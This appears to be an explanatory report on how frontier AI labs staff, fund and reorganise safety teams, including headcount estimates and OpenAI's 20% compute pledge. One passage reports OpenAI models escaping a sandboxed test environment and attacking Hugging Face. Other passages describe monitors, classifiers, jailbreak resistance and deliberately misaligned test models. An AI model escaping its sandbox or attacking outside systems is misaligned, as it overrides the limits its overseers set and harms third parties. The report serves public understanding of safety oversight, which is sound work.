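# How AI labs staff, fund and reorganise their alignment and safety teams

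## What safety teams at AI labs do and where they sit

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its core business is capability work, which mainly aims to make models more able. Frontier labs also employ people whose main task is to reduce the harm that models might do. "Safety team" is a loose name for any group of these people. Some safety teams work on alignment, the research and training meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Others look for dangerous abilities in models, block misuse or write rules.

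### From training to release

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Labs spend this on data, specialised labour and computing power (compute), which they measure in specialised chips and hours of use.

Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but which developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant.

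Developers shape the model in post-training, which needs less compute than pre-training but a great deal of labour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for desired results and penalise it for others. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. They then connect it to the other parts of a product, including filters for harmful content, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it.

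Safety staff can work at every stage of a model's development and use. They can remove dangerous information from the data before pretraining, help decide during post-training what the model should refuse, test it before launch, and look for abuse afterwards. Labs traditionally ran their safety checks before a release, but Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) describes a shift to testing throughout development, because models that use tools and work through many steps can fail in ways that a single-question test does not reveal.

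OpenAI had a more pressing reason to start earlier, because its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-source AI. No customer was using the models when this happened. The incident came to light in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the process that followed. A model is used first in research, inside sandboxes (sealed computing environments) with no live internet access, then by OpenAI's employees for practical work, and finally by the public. It needs a safety review before each new stage.

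OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modelled on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. The proposal would give safety staff grounds to object during training, months before anyone has set a launch date.

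### The kinds of safety team

Alignment research is the safety work closest to model training. Anthropic's Alignment team develops methods and datasets for training the company's model, Claude, to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", then tests whether Claude behaves that way across a broad range of circumstances.

Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally by examining the learned connections and patterns of activity that produce its answers. On its research page, Anthropic gives its Interpretability team the mission of understanding large language models in this way "as a foundation for AI safety". Reading a model's internal activity already has a practical use in OpenAI's monitoring system, which checks that activity at every token, or fragment of text, the model produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber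 risks* (2026).

Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse, such as filters, monitoring and account checks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes what its Safeguards team does at each stage of a model's life. The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. It writes the usage policy, advises the staff who fine-tune Claude, tests new models, and runs classifiers, which are smaller or specially instructed models that check live traffic for violations. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The team also investigates whole accounts, since some campaigns look harmless when each message is viewed alone.

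A different group usually assesses catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether models could cause disasters, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks, and designing ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this.

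Such a group works from a safety framework, a lab's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" in one of them until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with this one but covers legal duties, such as those under the European Union's AI Act, and depends on compute thresholds set by law.

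Responsibility and policy teams are the hardest to define. Google has an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and also studies how people interact with chatbots. At OpenAI, a preparedness team would do the risk testing.

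Anthropic also set up a Safeguards Research Team to address both misuse by people and misalignment in the model itself. Its remit covered resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and monitoring.

All this makes news about "the safety team" easy to misread. The group in DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) was the responsibility team, according to the article's own summary, though the headline could suggest that Google had moved its alignment researchers into a policy department. Jackson Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) is about Johannes Heidecke, the head of a division called Safety Systems. OpenAI has often had several safety groups at once. The first version of its framework lists Preparedness, Safety Systems, Superalignment and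 Policy Research separately. An early list in Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* has six teams, including Security and Trust & Safety. Readers therefore can't tell much from a report that a lab has closed or doubled its safety team unless they know which group it was and who does that group's work now.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

Even with the right team identified, it can be hard to say how much of its work is safety work. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers fix this largely by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. This makes the model far more useful, and so easier to sell, but also easier to control, because a model that follows instructions can follow an instruction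 to refuse, to stop or to stay within limits. Because the same training produces both results, nobody can cleanly divide the staff hours or chips between safety and commercial work.

The overlap between alignment and capabilities work has probably grown. Capability gains used to come mostly from larger models and more pretraining, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they now come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. Alignment staff also do much of their work in post-training. Anthropic's Alignment team, for instance, is responsible for the "persona" of Claude as an assistant, which matters for safety and is a large part of the product.

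Some tasks are clearly safety work or clearly capabilities work. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is safety work, since it does nothing to improve the model. A bigger pretraining run is capabilities work, since it does not in itself make the model safer. But a lab can honestly classify a lot of other work as either, and a lab that wants its safety effort to look large has an obvious reason to call that work safety.

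### What safety teams need and what they produce

Safety teams compete with capability teams for people, compute and time before release. The people are expensive and often qualified for both kinds of work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering $550,000 for a new head of preparedness. Aleksander Madry, a previous head, moved in 2024 to a job on AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of it. This was a reassignment, meaning a move to other work within the same company, whether or not the former team continues.

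Safety experiments and monitors need scarce chips that could otherwise train or run models. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used to run the models it covers. That figure applies only to the monitored activity, so it is a poor guide to safety's share of OpenAI's total compute. Anthropic describes the same pressure on its classifiers, which have to process trillions of tokens without adding much to the computing bill.

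Safety teams have less time as labs release models more often. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff in a July 2026 memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Chen also acknowledged that the demands on safety were rising.

One episode that August used all three. After the Hugging Face attack, and with early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Engineers rebuilt the research environments and extended the monitoring. In mid-August the largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting for upgraded environments. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

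Managers have little reason to dispute most of what safety teams produce, such as papers, test results and filters. They have more reason to dispute a recommendation to delay or change a model, because it can lose the company revenue or put it behind competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two documents that inform this recommendation: a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads both, judges the remaining risk and advises on deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

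Anthropic's arrangement has been similar. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a 2025 talk, a member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team explains that the team reviews the company's own capability and safeguards reports, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic has since rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reads the new version as giving a say over big capability advances to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, but sees little in it that binds the company.

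Objections sometimes change what a lab ships. Testers found that Anthropic's tool for letting Claude operate a computer could help people generate and distribute spam, so before launching it the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Both examples come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to publicise such cases than to mention advice their managers turned down.

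### Positions in the company

A separate safety unit has its own head and reports its findings to the company's leaders without going through the managers who build the models. OpenAI's Preparedness team came close to this before the summer of 2026. According to TNW, one named team was then responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical threshold.

Embedded safety staff work inside research or product teams and report to those teams' managers. Mark Chen moved OpenAI towards this model in July 2026 by putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen defended the change as bringing safety into decisions earlier, while critics saw it as a loss of independence.

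A safety team in a policy or legal department sits with the people who deal with governments, regulators and the company's public position. Google placed its responsibility team in this kind of department in 2026. Two years earlier, Google's *Building for our AI future* had announced the opposite approach for other Responsible AI teams, which would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

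Embedded evaluators, unlike embedded staff, work for outside organisations, but the lab gives them access similar to that of its employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) names the first four at OpenAI as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model, and may question the researchers who built it. Goodfire's assignment is to analyse models during training for both debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The overlap between safety and capability work therefore extends to outside assessors.

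## How many people work on safety, and how labs count them

When much of a lab's work could fairly be classed as either safety or capability, the lab can honestly give very different numbers for its safety staff. Labs usually give no number, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found while writing *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Nearly every public count therefore comes from outsiders, former employees or anonymous sources, who disagree about whom to count.

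### The public counts

When the labs declined to help, Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. According to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at four labs. It defined that work broadly, to cover alignment, security and the protection of users' mental health, and it counted fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Olson concedes that the search probably still missed some relevant staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the results too low, but again declined to supply their own.

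*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a survey posted online, uses a much narrower definition. It covers teams that work full-time on technical safety research or interpretability, and lists governance staff separately. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess". Several readers thought the guesses were too low. One noted that the author had revised earlier years' figures only upwards, and suggested that the new totals might need to rise by another 50 to 100%.

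Two news articles add figures from people with inside knowledge. Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, for *Exodus at OpenAI*, and The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* cites people familiar with xAI.

| Lab | Date | Safety staff | Group covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined | March 2026 | 373 | Anyone doing safety-related work | Mint |
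| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | Anyone doing safety-related work | Mint |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40 | Technical safety researchers | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30, plus 10 in governance | Technical safety researchers | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15, plus 10 in governance | Technical safety researchers | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
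| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | Researchers on long-term risks | Goldman |
| Meta | 2025 | 5 | Superintelligence alignment and safety group | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| xAI | Most of 2025 | 2 or 3 | Team preventing major harms | The Washington Post |

Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI is the best known of these and the oldest. He said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work, and that resignations during 2024 had cut the group by nearly half. The estimate is one critic's recollection, made four months after he left. He acknowledged that it excludes people working on the safety of OpenAI's current models, and some former members of its Superalignment team who had moved to teams where they could do similar research. OpenAI replied that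 it was proud of its safety record, but Goldman reports no figure from the company. There is no reliable recent count of the same kind of researcher at OpenAI. The 2025 guess of 15 is close to the number left by Kokotajlo's estimate, though it could easily be wrong by half.

The nearest equivalent at Google DeepMind is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. In 2024 a member of the team said that it and the Frontier Safety team together could defensibly be counted as anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary. Even the higher figure leaves out some of the people at DeepMind who worked on the safety of existing products. Adding the roughly 90 people on Google's responsibility team would about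 triple the number. A reliable figure for the alignment team in 2026 is hard to find.

xAI's tiny team had the job of stopping users from, for example, building cyberweapons with the company's chatbot. Two people gave The Washington Post its size, and the newspaper contrasted it with dozens of staff on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The social network X, also owned by Elon Musk, had safety teams of its own, which the figure doesn't cover. For Meta there is only the guess of five people in a group that was new in 2025. That says almost nothing about how many people across Meta work on misuse or product safety, and no reliable number exists for them.

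### Safety staff as a share of the company

The 373 people working on safety at the four labs that Glass.ai examined make up a little over 3% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000. The percentage for a single company depends heavily on how safety work is defined. This is easiest to see at Anthropic, because its stock-market prospectus gives a firm total for its workforce.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount rose by about 170% in the last year of that period, which implies roughly 2,000 employees in September 2025 and is consistent with the often-repeated figure of about 2,300 for the end of that year. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees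 Millionaires* gives an estimate of more than 2,500, taken from Fortune in November 2026, which looks badly out of date compared with the filing. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also gives about 5,300. Calculating the share of employees who work on safety also requires the number of safety staff, which still has to come from the outside estimates.

The share of Anthropic's staff working on safety depends on who is counted. In 2025, it had about 40 full-time technical safety researchers among 2,000 employees, or 2%. Glass.ai, which also counts security and other safety-related work, found 119 people. That is about 5% of the workforce at the end of 2025, and somewhat less of the larger workforce of March 2026. Anthropic told Mint's columnist that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, since safety work runs through all its key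 teams. If Glass.ai's search had missed, say, 200 people in security, safeguards and policy, the share would be 14%. The 200 is hypothetical, but no public information rules it out.

Both ends of this range are honest counts. The small number is the right one for how many people are trying to solve alignment, because an account-security engineer doesn't work on that problem. But that engineer should be included in a count of people working to stop criminals from misusing Claude. The figures are misleading when a critic compares one lab's researchers with another lab's whole safeguards operation, or when a lab answers a question about alignment staffing with a total that includes its lawyers.

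Growth also changes the share of a lab's staff who work on safety. If Anthropic had added no safety staff after March 2026, its 119 safety staff would have fallen to about 2% of the company by September. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees to safety work in 2026, which would nearly double Glass.ai's count, but they make up only about 2% of its 5,300 employees.

A comparison with technical staff might be fairer, since a lab can hire hundreds of salespeople without doing any less for safety. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that in early March 2026 sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. The 40 technical safety researchers were a fiftieth of Anthropic's employees in 2025, but would have been about a sixth of its research staff if its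 existing workforce had the same mix as its vacancies.

That calculation probably makes Anthropic look better than it should. Sales roles made up only 17% of its openings a year earlier, so researchers were likely a larger share of its existing staff than of its new vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and they have no separate category for safety. The labs' technical headcounts are still guesswork, and so is the time that embedded safety staff spend on safety, which can't be found by searching job titles.

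### Where safety staff come from

Some newcomers enter through fellowships, but public figures don't show how many fellows or new graduates go on to permanent safety jobs. Labs also hire from independent research groups, but that pool is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, of whom roughly 90 were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. That leaves about 510 people elsewhere, so a lab that hired 50 of them would take about a tenth.

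The labs have also been recruiting from universities and government. In June 2026 Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, listed the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas among academics who had left for Google DeepMind or the Anthropic Institute. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had gone to DeepMind, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball to OpenAI. Whether such people count as safety staff depends on the definition. Pay is part of the attraction, since an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in these subjects, but access to unreleased work may matter more. Hashim worries that the labs are absorbing experts who could criticise them from outside, much as industries hire their former regulators.

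Rival labs are the third source of safety researchers. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team and led its work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team. Her new manager is Jan Leike, who made the same move in 2024 after leading safety research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Such transfers raise one lab's headcount and lower another's without increasing the number of safety researchers in the industry.

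When Leike changed labs, Fortune (2024) suggested that a lab's commitment to safety was starting to help it recruit, alongside pay packages of up to $10 million and access to scarce chips. Anthropic seems to select for people who care about safety. Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One anonymous applicant admitted that they would not be happy.

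### Carlsmith's case for and against joining

Many people who worry about AI think nobody should take these jobs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined the question at length when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave.

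Carlsmith's main reason was that he might do more good there than elsewhere. He thought his background suited the task, and he wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had been writing about. He took seriously the objection that the greatest danger may come from AIs that disobey their specification, in which case its wording hardly matters. He answered that an obedient model could still cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear, and that the wording affects other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

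The broadest argument against joining is that frontier labs do more harm than good by speeding up a dangerous race, and that a new employee adds to the harm. Carlsmith judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would have liked. A leading lab can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation in ways that outsiders can't. But he was wary of any hope that relied on Anthropic doing these things at crippling commercial cost. He also didn't think the company's overall effect settled the matter, since a person's work can be beneficial inside a harmful institution. One reader objected that this overlooks the option of opposing the institution, for instance by campaigning for an international treaty.

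Others think safety-minded people should focus on slowing or stopping AI development, and that they can do this better from outside the labs. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important, but argued that a pause is useful largely because it gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, and that someone has to do that research. He added that some of the best support for restraint, such as credible evidence of danger, may come from within the labs.

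Carlsmith had a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Concentration encourages groupthink, makes people reluctant to criticise the company and leaves the field exposed if the company fails. He accepted that he was making this worse, but went because he thought Anthropic was the best place for him to do the specification work. A researcher in a more ordinary role would find that harder to argue.

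Employment can also change what people say and believe. Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, except on his own work there, but recognised that social pressure and confidentiality might still restrain him. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see his shares lose their value. That precaution became more relevant a year later, when Anthropic went public. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimated that its employees then held $232 billion of equity together.

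A well-known critic who joins a lab may seem to vouch for it. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by stating his disagreements openly in an essay. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, said that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and thought that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, from trying. One reader called the essay a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight. Readers can't fully check how he weighed them, because he chose not to explain what else he might have done with his time, which he thought was the consideration most likely to make him leave.

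## Computing power promised to safety research, and what was given

Alignment researchers at a frontier lab need chips for most of their work. They learn about a model by running it many times, retraining it and comparing the results, and some experiments require training their own model. Without enough chips, they can't test their ideas on large models.

### Why alignment research needs compute

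OpenAI made an ambitious case for using large amounts of compute for safety research in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says that developers usually train models on people's judgements, but people won't be able to judge the work of a system far more intelligent than they are. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to align stronger systems.

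Every step of that plan requires computing power. The team would train models using other models to evaluate their work, so it would have to run the evaluators too. It would run models on a great many inputs to search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems in their internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests could catch them, and each would take an extra training run that produces nothing the company can sell.

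Leike thought the plan could work because, for many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that this was also true of alignment research, so researchers could get much more done by automating parts of it. On that view, adding chips would partly substitute for hiring researchers.

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually takes less compute than training a frontier model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A small share of a lab's compute is therefore weak evidence that the lab neglects safety. Refused requests for compute are better evidence, because they show that researchers wanted to run experiments and couldn't.

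### How a lab divides its chips

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus breaks down its compute spending in unusual detail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion, or at most 27%, and free access to Claude for up to another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers had accounted for up to 44% of a much smaller total.

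Anthropic keeps one pool of chips for all its work and, as Tom's Hardware notes, has not explained how it allocates them. Its draft prospectus gives no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on Reuters. Anthropic did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

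A lab can't easily end this competition by buying more compute. Anthropic links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and its customers want more than it can supply. It can buy extra compute at short notice, but typically pays more for it. In any given quarter, a lab that gives more chips to safety mostly has to take them from customers or capability research.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled the choice between taking compute for safety research from customers and taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service somewhat but leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each one arrives. But the delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to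 the risks at each level along the way, and customers wait longer for better models. In the model, the better source depends on how much customers gain once the frontier work is finished. If they gain a great deal, the loss from delay is large and the compute should come from customers. If they gain less, capability research should contribute as well.

In Gan's baseline, a safety effort that diverts compute from customers, most heavily early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Starting from a 25% risk, it cuts the chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about risk and learning that nobody has measured, so they are a poor guide to the actual danger. The model also describes a regulator trying to minimise catastrophe, whereas a lab loses revenue when it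 takes chips from customers.

At OpenAI, senior executives decided how to allocate computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn's 2024 investigation for Fortune, describes a compute budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for a new project. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the Superalignment team when its requests had been denied, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Under this system, a safety team has to persuade executives who are also responsible for the rest of the company's research. Kahn's sources thought that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to do that.

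### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it was starting the team "and dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the announcement, it dedicated the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute may not have been promised to the team alone.

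Even Leike was imprecise about who would get the computing power. In an interview that month for *24* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he said that the 20% was for "this effort", meaning the team's, and then in the same sentence broadened that to alignment. He was also proud of the amount, writing in a post quoted by AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

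OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but many people thought it had promised more. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast told listeners that the company would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, which sounds like a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever run. The promise did not cover the computing power OpenAI secured later, and the company was about to secure far more.

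In May 2024, days after Jan Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, said that leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra compute even though its total budget was far below 20%. The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that a shortage of chips had kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

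The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the boardroom fight can't be the whole explanation.

Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. People who wanted more chips for a project are also not neutral witnesses, but their accounts of the shortage match Leike's public complaint that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

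That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked OpenAI to describe its steps towards fulfilling its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, failing that, to give the actual percentage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would continue to uphold its promise, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company. Altman repeated this the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced.

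The wording had changed along the way:

| Statement | Compute covered | Period | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% of what it had secured by then | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, by the new team and others |
| Leike on AXRP, July 2023 | 20% of what it had secured "so far" | Team's goal set for mid-2027 | The team's effort, or alignment |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% of what it "had secured" | Several years | Safety work across the company |
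| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | None given | Safety work across the company |

OpenAI is right that it never promised the whole 20% to one team, and the original announcement says others would contribute. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. The announcement describes the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Compute used for a ChatGPT misuse filter would count towards the promise in Kwon's letter, but it is hard to see how it could count towards the 2023 promise.

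The broader version also suited a change in OpenAI's priorities. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. A company may reasonably prefer that approach, but it would be using the compute for a different purpose from the one it had announced.

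### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

The amount of computing OpenAI promised is unclear, as is its purpose. If the company meant to set aside a fifth of the chips it had secured by July 2023, it had to provide 20% of those chips' annual capacity in each of the four years. If it meant a fifth of one year's capacity, spread evenly over four years, it had to provide only 5% a year. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team which it was. The company might even have planned to supply 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

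"Secured" is vague too, since it could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Including it would make C larger, but C would still be fixed while the company's fleet of chips keeps growing, which is the pledge's main weakness.

If, for illustration, the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, after three years it will be 2.5³ = 15.6 times its original size, or 15.6C. Safety's share would then be 1.3% if OpenAI promised 0.20C a year, and 0.3% if it promised 0.05C.

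| Years after the pledge | Size of fleet | 0.20C a year, as a share | 0.05C a year, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5C | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 6.3C | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 15.6C | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 39.1C | 0.5% | 0.1% |

After three years, OpenAI would have to supply 3.1C a year to give safety research a fifth of the company's total computing power. That is more than 15 times the larger of the two promised amounts.

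The true growth rate may well be higher. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year. If its fleet grew at the same rate, the shares after three years would be 0.7% and 0.2%. Newer chips usually do more work per dollar, which would make the fleet grow faster than the spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so its fleet was growing faster than the world's.

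Anthropic made no such pledge, but its accounts show how a fixed sum shrinks as a share of growing spending. You reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A fifth of the 2023 figure, about $87 million, would be roughly 0.2% of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate.

When a company's fleet is growing, it can also meet its promise with a smaller share of its chips by waiting. If OpenAI owed 0.20C in total and supplied 0.01C in each of the first three years, it would have 0.17C left to supply in the fourth. That would be about 1% of its fleet at the start of the year and less by the end. OpenAI would have kept its promise, but the researchers would have had very little computing power for three years of a four-year project, while the models they were trying to learn to control became much stronger.

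This makes a more recent figure hard to interpret. In 2026 the New Yorker published an 18-month investigation which, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, found that the Superalignment team received only 1 to 2% of compute. If that means 1 to 2% of everything OpenAI was running in May 2024, it can be compared with the pledge. After ten months of 2.5-fold annual growth, the fleet would be about 2.1C, so 0.20C a year would be about 9% of it and 0.05C about 2.3%. The team was therefore probably getting a little less than even the smaller amount, and a small fraction of the larger one.

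That is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't give its "chief basic research bet" the support that readers of the announcement would have expected. It doesn't prove that the company broke the literal pledge, because other teams' work may count and the four years don't end until July 2027. If all safety work counts and the pledge was for only 0.20C in total, OpenAI has very probably kept it already. At the illustrative growth rate, the July 2026 fleet could supply 0.20C in about five days.

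### Making a compute pledge checkable

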